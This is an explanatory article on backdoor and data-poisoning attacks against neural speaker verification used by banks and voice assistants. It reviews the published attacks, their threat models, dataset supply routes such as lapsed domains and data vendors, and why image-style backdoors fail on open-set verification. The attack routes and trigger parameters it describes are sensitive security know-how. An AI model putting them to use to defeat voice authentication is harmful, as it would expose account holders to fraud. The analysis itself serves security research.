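# Backdoor Poisoning of Speaker Verification Systems Through Third-Party Audio

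## How speaker verification works and what a backdoor is

Speaker verification determines from a voice whether a speaker is who they claim to be. Voice assistants use it to tell their owner from a visitor, and banks use it to authenticate customers over the phone. *MASTERKEY* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists Google Assistant, Siri, HSBC and Chase among the services that had adopted it. The leading systems rely on a neural network, and training a good one takes recordings of thousands of people. Few companies can record that much speech themselves, so most use public datasets and outside suppliers.

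That dependence lets an attacker who tampers with some of the training audio plant a backdoor, a hidden association between a sound the attacker chooses and an outcome the attacker wants. In speaker verification, that outcome is acceptance. The backdoored system still recognises its users and rejects strangers, but it also accepts the attacker's sound as a user's voice. *Backdoor Attack Against Speaker Verification* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with a different sound for each group of similar voices in the training data.

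### Training, enrolment, verification

In the training stage, engineers train a neural network $f$ on utterances from many speakers, each utterance labeled with its speaker. The network turns an utterance $x$ into an embedding $f(x)$, a vector whose length is the same for every recording. *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* (Lepage and Dehak, 2026) describes the aim as putting embeddings of the same speaker close together and those of different speakers far apart, whatever the words, room or microphone.

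Enrolment comes later, and usually involves someone whose voice the network never met in training. The new user records a few utterances $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and the system stores the average of their embeddings:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)$$

This average, the centroid of the user's embeddings, serves as the stored voiceprint. The network itself stays as it was.

At the verification stage somebody claims to be that user and speaks. The system computes the embedding of the new utterance and measures its cosine similarity to the voiceprint:

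$$s(f(x), v) = \frac{f(x) \cdot v}{\lVert f(x)\rVert \, \lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system accepts the claim if the cosine exceeds a threshold $T$. Text-dependent verification requires a set phrase such as "OK Google", while text-independent verification works with any words.

Real embeddings have a few hundred numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the similarity threshold is 0.7 and a user enrols with two utterances whose embeddings are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). The voiceprint is their average, (0.7, 0.7, 0), which has length 0.99. The user comes back with a cold, and the new embedding is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48), which has length 1. Its dot product with the voiceprint is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.64 × 0.7 = 0.868, so the similarity is 0.868 / 0.99, or about 0.88, and the system accepts the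 claim. An impostor's voice gives (0.6, 0, 0.8), which also has length 1. The dot product is 0.42 and the similarity is about 0.42, so the system rejects the claim.

The system compares only the two vectors, so any sound whose embedding is close enough to $v$ will pass, whether or not it is speech. An attacker who could make the network map a short burst of noise to a vector like (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) would get in without ever having heard the user. The attacker would arrange this mapping during training.

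### How the network learns to separate voices

Three kinds of network recur in research on these attacks. The version of the d-vector in *Generalized End-to-End Loss for Speaker Verification* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2017) is the output, scaled to length one, of a recurrent network (an LSTM) that reads the recording frame by frame. The x-vector in *X-Vectors* (Snyder, Garcia-Romero and colleagues, 2018) comes from a time-delay network. Its layers process windows of neighbouring frames, and the network then pools simple statistics over the whole recording into one vector. *ECAPA-TDNN* (Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck, 2020) improves on the x-vector mainly by learning which frames matter for which features before pooling them, and by combining the output of several layers. Its embeddings have 192 numbers.

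There are two common ways to train such a network. Engineers can train it to name the speaker of each training utterance, then discard the final naming layer and keep the embedding just before it. Or they can train the embeddings directly, for which Wan and colleagues at Google devised the generalized end-to-end loss (GE2E). A loss is the number that training is meant to reduce. Zhai and colleagues used GE2E to train the models they attacked.

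GE2E imitates enrolment and verification inside each training step. A batch holds $N$ speakers with $M$ utterances each; Wan and colleagues used 64 speakers and 10 utterances. Write $e_{ji}$ for the embedding of utterance $i$ by speaker $j$, and $c_k$ for the centroid of speaker $k$ within the batch. The similarity of each utterance to each centroid is

$$S_{ji,k} = w \cos(e_{ji}, c_k) + b$$

where $w$ (always positive) and $b$ are numbers that the network learns along with everything else. The loss for one utterance is then

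$$L(e_{ji}) = -S_{ji,j} + \log \sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(S_{ji,k})$$

The first term falls as the utterance moves towards its own speaker's centroid. The second falls as the utterance moves away from other speakers' centroids, and the nearest of these has the most effect because the exponential magnifies the largest similarities.

For example, suppose a batch has two speakers, with $w = 10$ and $b = -5$, the starting values that Wan and colleagues recommend. An utterance with cosine 0.5 to its own centroid and 0.6 to the other has similarities of 0 and 1, and a loss of about 1.31. Once training has moved the cosines to 0.9 and 0.2, the similarities are 4 and −3 and the loss is about 0.001. That utterance now contributes very little gradient, so training concentrates on utterances that are still near the wrong speaker's centroid. When the method compares an utterance with its own speaker, it leaves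 that utterance out of the centroid, since otherwise the utterance would partly be matching itself.

*Large Margin Softmax Loss for Speaker Verification* (2019) points out that if one drops $b$ and replaces each centroid with a learned vector for that speaker, GE2E becomes a form of the ordinary classifier loss. With either loss, the label on a recording determines which direction its embedding moves in during training. The loss has no other information about who is talking. A recording with an added noise or a false label affects training as strongly as a clean, correctly labeled one.

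### The speech datasets

Four public datasets recur in the experiments. The oldest is TIMIT, a collection of read American English in eight dialects, published in *TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus* (Garofolo, Lamel and colleagues, 1993). OpenSLR's *LibriSpeech ASR corpus* (ASR stands for automatic speech recognition) contains read English from audiobooks. The table's speaker count for LibriSpeech comes from *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (Fortier, Joshi and colleagues, 2025). An Oxford group created both VoxCeleb datasets, introducing the first in *VoxCeleb* (Nagrani, Chung and Zisserman, 2017) and the second in *VoxCeleb2* (Chung, Nagrani and Zisserman, 2018).

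| Dataset | Speakers | Amount of speech | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT | 630 | about 5 hours, ten sentences per speaker | recorded at Texas Instruments |
| LibriSpeech | 2,484 | about 1,000 hours | LibriVox audiobooks |
| VoxCeleb1 | 1,251 | 352 hours, 153,516 utterances | YouTube videos of celebrities |
| VoxCeleb2 | 6,112 | 2,442 hours, 1,128,246 utterances | YouTube videos of celebrities |

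An attack that succeeds on TIMIT has been shown to work on clean sentences from a few hundred people. The VoxCeleb recordings are rougher, with chatter, laughter, music and poor microphones. Software assembled them without human annotators by searching YouTube for each celebrity's name and keeping the parts of each video where the face matched the celebrity and the lip movements matched the sound. Chung and colleagues checked a sizeable subset of VoxCeleb2 by hand and found very few wrong labels.

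None of the 5,994 speakers in VoxCeleb2's development set appear in VoxCeleb1. Researchers can therefore train on one and test on the other, much as a real service must verify customers who were not in its training data.

### Verification and identification

Much of the published work on backdoors in voice systems concerns a related task, speaker identification. An identification system picks one name from a list fixed during training. Nagrani and colleagues' network had 1,251 outputs, one per celebrity, and chose the right one for 80.5% of test recordings. For verification, they trained again without the 40 celebrities whose names begin with E and tested only on those 40. Identification of this kind is called a closed-set task, and verification is called an open-set task.

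The difference matters a lot to an attacker. In *GDBack* (2026), an attack on closed-set identification, the attacker alters a small share of the training recordings and labels them all as one chosen speaker. The network can learn to output that label because the speaker is already on its list. A bank customer who enrols next year has no label in this year's training data. Guo and colleagues show formally that the usual backdoor objective contains the target's label, which an unknown victim doesn't have.

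Fortier and colleagues distinguish the target speaker from the victim. The target speaker is someone in the training data whose label the attacker ties to the sound. The victim is the enrolled user whom the attacker wants to impersonate. These are the same person in identification but usually different people in verification, where the attack depends on whether the system will also accept the sound as the victim's voice.

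### Two kinds of error

A verification system errs when it accepts an impostor (a false acceptance) or rejects the genuine user (a false rejection). Raising the threshold $T$ reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. To describe a system with one number, researchers find the threshold at which the two error rates are equal and report that rate, called the equal error rate (EER). If at some threshold a system accepts 20 of 1,000 impostors and rejects 20 of 1,000 genuine users, its EER is 2%.

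EERs have fallen considerably since 2017. That year, Nagrani and colleagues measured 8.8% on the original VoxCeleb1 test set for i-vectors, the statistical method that came before neural embeddings, and 7.8% for their own network. Desplanques and colleagues reached 0.87% in 2020 with their ECAPA-TDNN network. *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning* (2025), which starts from a large pre-trained speech model, reports 0.12%. These figures depend heavily on how similar the impostors are to the target speakers. ECAPA-TDNN's EER was 2.12% on a harder test that only compares speakers of the same nationality and gender.

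Zhai and colleagues define the EER slightly differently, as the average of the two error rates at the threshold that minimises their sum. Because the threshold where the two rates are equal is among those they consider, their EER can never be higher than the ordinary one and may be a little lower. The difference hardly matters when they compare a poisoned model with a clean one, but it makes their figures harder to compare with those from other studies.

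### Backdoors, triggers and poisoned data

A backdoor's trigger is the sound that activates it, such as a tone, a click, a spoken sentence or a subtle change to the whole recording. The attacker plants the backdoor by poisoning, which means altering part of the training data before training begins. Gu and colleagues introduced this method for neural networks in an attack called BadNets, which others have since adapted to speech.

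In a backdoor attack, the attacker changes what the model has learned. This requires access to the training data or the finished model beforehand, but may require nothing from the victim. Among the better-known attacks on voice systems, replaying a recording, splicing speech and converting speech into the victim's voice all require a recording of the victim, while an adversarial attack adds a carefully computed disturbance to the input and does not change the model.

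Poisoning comes in two forms. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to recordings of various people and relabels them all as the target speaker. Because the voices differ and the trigger stays the same, the network learns to connect the trigger with the label. A listener who knows the speakers will notice that the labels are wrong. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker changes the audio but leaves every label correct, so a listener has no wrong label to notice. The network is usually harder to backdoor this way, because it can already predict the label from the speaker's real voice. *DRL-CLBA* (2026) is a clean-label attack on speech classifiers.

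The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered. *SpeechGuard* (2026) defines it as $P/N$, the number of poisoned samples divided by the number of all training samples. Attackers advertise low rates because a low rate makes the attack harder to notice and easier to carry out, so it matters which denominator they use. In the smallest attack by Fortier and colleagues, the attacker poisons 20% of the segments from 250 selected speakers, which is 0.85% of the whole training set. With twenty target speakers, each with its own trigger and its own 250 selected speakers, poisoning 20% of the selected speakers' segments alters 16.63% of the training set.

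### Measuring an attack

For identification, the attack success rate is the share of recordings containing the trigger that the model assigns to the target speaker. *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (2026) pairs it with benign accuracy, the share of clean recordings that the infected model still classifies correctly. For verification, the EER measures performance on clean recordings, but the definition of attack success rate is less standard. Fortier and colleagues use the share of attempts in which an impostor with the trigger passes as the victim. Zhai and colleagues play all their triggers one after another against each enrolled user's voiceprint and use the share of enrolled users for whom at least one trigger passes.

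The second way of counting gives higher numbers for the same weakness. If each of 20 triggers had an independent 3% chance of passing, at least one would succeed against about 46% of users. An attacker could reach that rate only if the service allowed all 20 attempts before locking the account, and a limit of one attempt would keep the rate at 3%.

Fortier and colleagues followed earlier poisoning studies in setting the threshold at the EER operating point, which treats false acceptances and false rejections as equally bad. A bank would probably choose a stricter threshold, since a false acceptance does it more harm than asking a customer to try again. A stricter threshold lets through the same number of triggers or fewer, so success rates measured at the EER point may overstate the danger to such a service.

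An attacker needs both a high success rate and an unchanged EER. If a developer tests a new model on clean recordings and finds that the EER has risen from 1% to 3%, they will look for the cause or go back to the old model, and the backdoor will never reach a customer. The test won't reveal the backdoor if the EER is unchanged, because no clean recording contains the trigger.

A high attack success rate does not by itself show that a system has a backdoor. A network that gave every recording nearly the same embedding would accept the trigger for every victim, so its attack success rate could be close to 100%. But it would also accept every impostor, which means the attacker would only have broken the system. For the same reason, a careful experiment also plays the trigger to an untampered model, since a sound that already passes there does not depend on the poisoning.

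## How untrusted audio enters a training set

To build a dataset the size of VoxCeleb2 from its own volunteers, a company would have to recruit about 6,000 people and record about 24 minutes of speech from each, ideally over the phones, headsets and laptop microphones its customers use. Using other people's recordings avoids that work but gives the people who supply them a chance to tamper with the audio.

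Even a large dataset can leave out many of the people who will use the service. Guo and colleagues expect a provider to look for extra recordings of customers whose accent, age or gender its model handles badly. In their scenario, an attacker prepares a dataset to meet that need. *A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2023) considers companies that lack the computing power to train a network and adopt one that somebody else has trained.

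### The supply routes

The audio in a web-scraped corpus such as VoxCeleb comes from whoever uploaded the videos. An uploader could add a quiet tone to a celebrity interview before posting it, and the altered video would probably pass VoxCeleb's automatic face and lip checks. Those checks are meant to discard footage of anyone but the named celebrity, so the uploader has little influence on the label, and audio poisoned this way will normally carry the right speaker's name. Chung and colleagues' hand check of VoxCeleb2 looked for wrong labels, so it would probably have missed a correctly labeled interview with an added tone. The people who compile or mirror the corpus can change both the audio and the labels.

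LibriSpeech gets its audio from volunteers who read books aloud for LibriVox. A volunteer controls the recordings of one speaker, or of several if they sign up under several names. Most published attacks need control of far more data than that. Whoever hosts the finished corpus could alter every file, but all users should have the same files, so anyone who compares a tampered copy with an older one will see the difference. Guo and colleagues point out that some open audio datasets are meant for commercial use, which gives any poisoned recordings in them a direct path into products.

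A company that sells speech data can change anything in it, including the recordings, the labels and the list of speakers. So can a dishonest employee or a subcontractor with write access. The buyer will probably listen to a sample. If 1% of the files carry a trigger and the buyer plays 100 at random, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them has it. The buyer may still not hear it, because a trigger can be quiet. Zhai and colleagues set theirs 45 decibels below the loudest speech.

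Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing network a little further on a small set of new recordings, gives an attacker more influence with less audio. Guo and colleagues used poisoned sets of up to 500 TIMIT speakers and replaced 15% of each speaker's audio with the trigger. The largest set therefore needed a little over half an hour of trigger audio, whereas poisoning the same share of VoxCeleb2 would require 366 hours. Guo and colleagues add that the attack also threatens users who enrolled before the fine-tuning. This seems right if the provider recomputes the old voiceprints with the new network. If it keeps the old ones, the outcome depends on how far fine-tuning has moved the embeddings.

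A developer who downloads a ready-made speaker model, or a general speech encoder to build on, does not receive the audio it was trained on. Whoever trained the model chose the data, labels and loss function, and the developer can only test the finished network. Starting from somebody else's network is common, and Guo and colleagues started from six downloaded networks.

### Poisoning a dataset made of links

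Most poisoning research assumes the attacker can already change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider with little money could gain that ability. They studied ten image datasets whose maintainers publish a list of web addresses, each with a label or caption, from which users download the images themselves.

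The main attack, split-view poisoning, relies on the delay between compiling the list of image addresses and downloading the images. An address leads to a harmless image when the maintainer adds it, but later the domain expires and the attacker buys it. Anyone who then downloads the dataset gets whatever the attacker has put there. The attacker can pick domains by the labels attached to their images, but cannot change a label or add an address to the list.

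In May and August 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten image datasets and counted those that had lapsed and were for sale. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. Control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of captioned images, would have cost $60. Older datasets were easier to poison because more of their domains had lapsed. Three of the ten datasets are the most similar to VoxCeleb because they contain images of faces, mostly of celebrities, each labeled with one person's name.

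The same researchers describe another attack, frontrunning, on datasets built from scheduled snapshots of pages that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's snapshot software visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can work out to the minute when it will reach a page and edit the page just before. Wikipedia's editors revert vandalism within a few minutes on average, but the snapshot still contains the edit after they remove it from the page.

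Carlini and colleagues think split-view poisoning can work on any dataset distributed as a list of links, though they tested it only on images. It probably works much less well on a list of YouTube videos. All the links lead to one domain, which is not going to lapse. YouTube also gives every upload a new address, so even a video's owner can't replace the file, although YouTube's editor allows some changes to the soundtrack. An attacker would have to take over existing channels, or upload suitable videos before anyone compiles the corpus and hope that the collection software selects them. A speech corpus that linked to podcasts on hundreds of small websites would be about as exposed as the image datasets.

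Carlini and colleagues propose countering split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of every file, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. Six of the ten datasets now use hashes to check downloaded files. The checks also reject harmless changes, such as resizing or re-encoding an image. This would be a bigger problem with video links, because users who extract the audio with different software get slightly different files.

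The amount of poison needed is a further obstacle. Carlini and colleagues thought 0.01% of the data worth buying because earlier attacks on uncurated image datasets had often needed no more than that, though those attackers could also change the captions. Zhai and colleagues poisoned 15% of the data, as did Guo and colleagues in their main experiments. At 1%, Guo and colleagues still had success rates above 40% on three of the four networks they tried. One percent of VoxCeleb2 is about 11,000 utterances, or 24 hours of speech, and $1,000 would not have bought that large a share of any of the ten image datasets. Buying lapsed domains therefore looks like a poor way to attack speaker verification, unless someone finds an attack that needs far less poison.

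### What the published attacks assume

Four of the main papers on these attacks justify them by citing developers' reliance on outside data or models, but the papers assume very different attacker capabilities.

| Work | What the attacker controls | What the attacker lacks | Who could have this control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | the whole training set: can add, remove or change any recording | control of training; any information about enrolment | the seller or packager of the dataset |
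| Zhao and colleagues | the data and the training process, with full knowledge of the model | any information about enrolled users | the company that trains the model |
| Guo and colleagues | a dataset or model that the attacker publishes | knowledge of the provider's model and its other training data; recordings of victims | anyone whose dataset or model a provider will download |
| Fortier and colleagues | 20% of the segments of selected speakers, including the labels | knowledge of the model's architecture | someone with write access to part of a labeled dataset |

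Zhai and colleagues assume an attacker who has "full access to the training set" but never touches the training process. They call this the most restrictive setting for an attacker, which is true with respect to the training process, but full access to the data is still a lot to assume. The attacker needs every speaker's recordings to group the training speakers by voice, which a data vendor could do but a YouTube uploader or a LibriVox volunteer could not.

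In the attack by Zhao and colleagues, the network learns to match the attacker's own voice with every speaker. One version swaps the attacker's utterances into other speakers' training examples without changing the loss function, which is close to what a data supplier could do. The other adds a term to the loss function, which a supplier cannot do through data alone. On TIMIT, when any of the attacker's utterances could serve as the trigger, the version with the altered loss succeeded in 91.0% of cases and the version without it in 36.1%. A company that buys only recordings and trains the model itself therefore avoids much of the danger.

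Guo and colleagues assume the attacker has the least access, but their attack depends on someone downloading a poisoned dataset and training on it. The attacker designs the trigger on a substitute model, publishes the dataset and receives a notification when somebody downloads it. In practice, the notification would show only that someone had downloaded the files, and the attacker would still have to find out which bank, if any, had trained on them.

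Fortier and colleagues describe an attacker with limited access. Their smallest attack, on 250 speakers, fits that description, but it targeted speaker identification. To attack verification, they altered recordings of 5,000 speakers, 83% of those in the training set. They also chose their victims by comparing embeddings of the enrolled speakers with those of the training speakers. A real attacker would need recordings of the victims to make that comparison.

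### Attacks that leave the training set alone

An attacker can tamper with enrolment instead of training. Suppose the attacker replaces half of a new user's enrolment utterances with recordings of their own voice. If the two voices have unit-length embeddings at right angles to each other, the average embedding has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each of them. A system with a threshold of 0.7 would accept both people, even though the network is unchanged.

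*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by Li and colleagues that combines false labels in training with attacker recordings at enrolment and succeeds up to 90% of the time. The attack relies on ten enrolment samples per user, but real systems usually take one to three. It also requires access to the service's customer records, which no supplier of training data would have.

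The term "poisoning" can be confusing because researchers use it for more than backdoor attacks. *Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems* (Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes backdoor triggers from targeted data poisoning, in which the attacker replaces some of a particular user's recordings with other audio. Targeted poisoning works when the system trains on its own users' recordings. Kamel and colleagues doubt that typical commercial systems do this, since they train the network offline and keep customers' recordings separate.

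Federated learning is another route. Many phones or companies train a shared model, each on its own recordings, and send only the resulting changes to the network to a central server, which combines them. A malicious participant can send changes that damage the model or plant a backdoor, and nobody else has the audio to check. Kamel and colleagues warn that an attacker controlling fewer than 10% of the participants could slow down training and raise the final EER. They present this as a problem for future research and describe no experiment, and a higher EER is not a backdoor. The server could discard unusual updates, but they point out that people with underrepresented voices also produce them. Discarding those updates would make the model worse for speakers it already serves badly.

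Adversarial examples, replay and voice cloning also work without tampering with training. To compute an adversarial disturbance, an attacker usually needs access to the network's internals or many attempts. FakeBob, an attack that uses the system's scores, needed thousands of queries for each sample, according to Kamel and colleagues. Later attackers avoided these queries by developing disturbances on substitute models, and reached a success rate of 89.3% against commercial services including Microsoft Azure. But these disturbances are fragile. One attack on x-vectors succeeded 98% of the time with digital files but 50% when the researchers played the sound through the air.

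### Does voice cloning make backdoors unnecessary?

A fraudster who can clone a customer's voice has little reason to spend months getting poisoned audio into a bank's training data. Kamel and colleagues rate the practical feasibility of poisoning as low and that of deepfakes (cloned or converted voices) as high. Cloning requires a few seconds of the victim's speech and no knowledge of the bank's model. Security testers have already used it to get past voice checks on real bank accounts.

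Guo and colleagues answer that cloning needs a recording of the victim, and many people keep their voices off the internet. This is a weak answer for an attack on one chosen person, because a voicemail greeting or a short phone call may be enough. It is stronger for a criminal with a stolen list of 10,000 account holders, who would need 10,000 recordings to clone their voices but only one trigger for a backdoor that matches everyone. Adversarial attacks can also work without a recording of the victim, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge in their own comparison. The answer does not apply to Fortier and colleagues' method of choosing victims, which uses embeddings of the victims' voices.

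A better argument for taking backdoors seriously is that they can evade detectors of synthetic speech. As banks install these detectors, cloned voices should become less effective. In Zhao and colleagues' attack, however, the system can accept the attacker's live voice, which such a detector would not flag. The attacker must control the training process, so the argument applies mainly to companies that take a finished model from someone else.

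### Where voice authentication is in use

Banks and call centres rarely publish their audits, so there is little public information on deployment. Kamel and colleagues rely largely on the trade press and market research. They list JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and TD Bank among the American institutions that have built voice authentication into customer service. Bank of Ireland invested €34 million in 2024, and its voice identification handles about 11,000 calls a day.

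At least one large supplier has left the market. In 2021, Amazon launched Connect Voice ID, which identified callers to companies' contact centres. The service stopped accepting new customers on May 20, 2025, and AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer* gives May 20, 2026 as the end of support. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* quotes a consultant, Simon Marchand, who blames the closure on Amazon's lack of expertise in the field. ValidSoft, a competitor with an interest in winning Voice ID's customers, also mentions end-of-life announcements for Microsoft's Nuance Gatekeeper products.

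Amazon recommended another supplier, Pindrop, to its customers, so these withdrawals don't mean that voice authentication is disappearing. If more call centres use the same few specialists, a backdoor in one company's model could reach many banks at once.

European regulators have questioned whether a voice alone counts as strong customer authentication under the EU's payment rules, and Kamel and colleagues see a shift towards using voice as one factor among several. With several factors, an attacker whose trigger passed the voice check would still need the customer's phone or PIN.

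Published research contains no documented case of anyone poisoning a speaker verification system in real use. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset in 2023. The frauds in Kamel and colleagues' survey of the literature up to March 2026 involved cloned voices, and the best-known victims were employees who believed they were talking to their bosses. In 2024, for instance, a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call with several fake executives. A backdoor attack could still have succeeded unnoticed, because the bank's logs would record the fraudster as a customer who had passed the voice check.

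## Why backdoors for image classifiers fail on verification

An attacker who gets poisoned audio into a training set still needs a method that works on speaker verification. The best-known method, BadNets, comes from image classification. On verification, it usually either has no effect or harms the system so much that a routine test would reveal the damage. Sound causes some difficulties, but BadNets fails mainly because a verification system has to judge people who were not in its training data.

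### How BadNets works

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg started with a network that read handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. They copied randomly chosen training images, added a bright pixel in the bottom right corner (which is always dark in ordinary images) and changed the labels. In one version, every 7 with the pixel was labeled 5. They tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a wrong label. The retrained network failed to give the attacker's answer on at most 0.09% of the altered images, and its error rate on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

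This works because the attacker changes the label. In a picture of a 7 labelled 5, the pen strokes indicate a 7, and only the trigger pixel predicts the label. *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022) gives this mismatch between image and label as the accepted explanation for BadNets' success. When Gu and colleagues relabelled each digit with the trigger as the next digit up, they found filters in the network's first layer that seemed to detect only the trigger.

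They then attacked a network that classifies American traffic signs as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The poisoned network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an unpoisoned network. It also misclassified a photograph of a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it.

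A classifier outputs the class with the highest score, so the trigger only has to raise the target class's score above the others, whether the scores are all high or all low. The target class must also exist when the attacker poisons the data. Later attacks on image classifiers keep this requirement. *BadPatches* (2025), which attacks a newer type of vision network, still assumes an attacker who picks a target class and can change both images and labels.

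### The missing label

A bank customer who enrols after training has no label in the training data. Suppose the attacker follows BadNets anyway and ties a tone to one training speaker, Anna. The network learns to place audio containing the tone near Anna's centroid. When the attacker claims to be the customer and plays the tone, the system in effect compares Anna's voice with the customer's voiceprint.

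The system should accept the tone about as often as it would accept Anna herself. At the equal-error threshold, that false-acceptance rate is roughly the EER, which was 4.3% for the clean d-vector network that Zhai and colleagues trained on TIMIT. The attacker could do as well by speaking in their own voice.

There are exceptions. If a celebrity whose interviews are in VoxCeleb opens a bank account, a backdoor tied to that celebrity's label should work against them. A victim may also happen to sound like someone in the training data, and Fortier and colleagues' attack on verification relies on this similarity.

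Gu and colleagues tested what happens to an image backdoor when the classes change after poisoning. They kept the feature-extracting layers of a poisoned network for American signs and retrained the rest on clean pictures of Swedish signs, which come in five classes instead of three. The new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. The trigger lowered accuracy much less in a network that had never been poisoned, from 72.7% to 70.2%.

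The neurons that detected the trigger still responded to it after retraining, so the backdoor had partly survived. But the trigger now caused errors in general instead of making the network assign signs to a class the attacker chose. Gu and colleagues counted this as a success because they aimed only to reduce accuracy in this experiment. The same effect would not help an impostor, because a trigger that scrambles an embedding makes the system reject the speaker, and the system would have rejected an impostor without the trigger.

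### One trigger for every speaker

An attacker who can't name the victim can instead target everyone. In the single-trigger attack, which Zhai and colleagues ran as a comparison for their own method, the attacker adds the same trigger to the audio of every training speaker, hoping that a sound associated with every known speaker will also match unknown ones.

Zhai and colleagues expected that tying every speaker to one trigger would either fail or "crash the model". Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that it draws all the speakers' embeddings together, so the system can no longer tell them apart. Which outcome occurs depends partly on whether the trigger is overlaid on speech or used alone.

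With an overlaid trigger, the recordings keep their correct labels, and the tone occurs equally often with each speaker. Zhai and colleagues trained on 90% of TIMIT's 630 speakers, or 567 people, so the tone leaves the probability of each speaker at 1 in 567. The voice still predicts the label well, and the network reduces its loss by ignoring the tone.

Engineers do the same thing on purpose. Fortier and colleagues, for example, mixed recorded noises and simulated room echoes into their training speech to make the network more robust. A tone added to everyone's speech is another such noise, so an impostor who adds it to their own voice should get nearly the same embedding as without it. The attack then fails and does little harm to the system.

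The second possibility is that the trigger is a recording by itself, with no speech, and that copies of it appear under all $K$ speakers' labels. The network can't ignore the tone now, because the recording contains nothing else. But the labels contradict each other. Write $S_k$ for the trigger's similarity score with speaker $k$, as in the GE2E loss. Averaged over the $K$ labels, the loss on the trigger is

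$$\bar{L} = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(S_k) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} S_k$$

This has a minimum of $\log K$, reached when all the scores are equal. If every score rises by the same amount, the first term grows by that amount and the second cancels it. So the loss determines the differences between the scores but not their level.

In a batch of 64 speakers with $w = 10$ and $b = -5$, for example, a trigger with a cosine of 0.9 to every centroid scores 4 with each and has an average loss of 4.16. A trigger with a cosine of 0 to every centroid scores −5 with each and has the same average loss, so training does not favor either one, even though almost any verification system would accept the first and almost none would accept the second. A trigger with a cosine of 0.9 to one speaker's centroid and 0 to the other 63 has an average loss of 8.87, so training would move it away from that speaker.

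This insensitivity to score level doesn't weaken an attack on an image classifier. But in verification the trigger's score has to exceed a threshold, and the loss does nothing to raise it above that threshold.

Other losses behave similarly. Wan and colleagues describe a second form of GE2E that compares an utterance with its own speaker and with the most similar other speaker. For a trigger with contradictory labels, the average loss reaches its minimum of 1 when all the scores are equal, again at any level. With the older tuple-based loss (TE2E), training alternates between pairs that should match and pairs that should not. The trigger appears equally often in both kinds of pair for each speaker, so on average the pulls toward that speaker and the pushes away cancel.

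*Large Margin Softmax Loss for Speaker Verification* points out that GE2E is very close to the ordinary classifier loss, so the result also applies to networks trained to identify speakers. The exception is losses that add a margin to the angle between an utterance and its own speaker's vector. With these losses, raising an already positive similarity to every speaker reduces the loss on the trigger, so training would raise that similarity as far as the speakers' positions allow.

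Guo and colleagues describe a complication they call the drifted centroid. Trigger recordings labeled as a speaker count towards that speaker's centroid during training. If 15% of a speaker's embeddings are the trigger's, and the trigger is at right angles to the speaker's real voice, the trigger's cosine with the mixed centroid is about 0.17 instead of 0. The attacker gains little from this, because a new customer enrols with clean speech and the voiceprint contains no trigger. But training also pulls each speaker's genuine utterances towards the mixed centroid. All the mixed centroids have a component in the trigger's direction, which may be one reason the speakers end up closer together.

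### How close one sound can be to everyone

Even if the attacker could make the network place the trigger anywhere they liked, the distances between the speakers would limit how similar the trigger could be to all of them at once.

Let the centroids $c_1, \dots, c_K$ have length one, and let any two of them have cosine $r$. Let $t$ be the trigger's embedding, also of length one, with the same similarity $s$ to each centroid. Adding up the similarities gives

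$$Ks = t \cdot (c_1 + \dots + c_K) \le \lVert c_1 + \dots + c_K \rVert = \sqrt{K + K(K-1)r}$$

and dividing by $K$ gives

$$s \le \sqrt{\frac{1 + (K-1)r}{K}}$$

The table gives the highest similarity that one sound can have to every speaker. The trigger reaches this limit when it points in the same direction as the average of the centroids.

| Cosine between any two speakers | 2 speakers | 20 speakers | 567 speakers |
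|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

One sound can easily match two people. With many speakers the limit is close to $\sqrt{r}$, so adding more hardly changes it. New customers are in nearly the same position as the training speakers. For example, someone whose voiceprint has a cosine similarity of 0.1 to each of the 567 centroids has a similarity of 0.31 to the best trigger.

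Guo and colleagues count an attack as successful if the similarity is above 0.75. For one trigger to reach 0.75 with all 567 speakers, $r$ has to be about 0.56. The speakers' embeddings would then have to lie close together in one part of the space, but the loss on clean speech pushes them apart.

Distances between real speakers vary. The same formula, with the average cosine in place of $r$, then limits the trigger's average similarity to the speakers. Its similarity to some speakers can be well above that average, so a single trigger may match a group of people who sound alike even if it can't match everyone.

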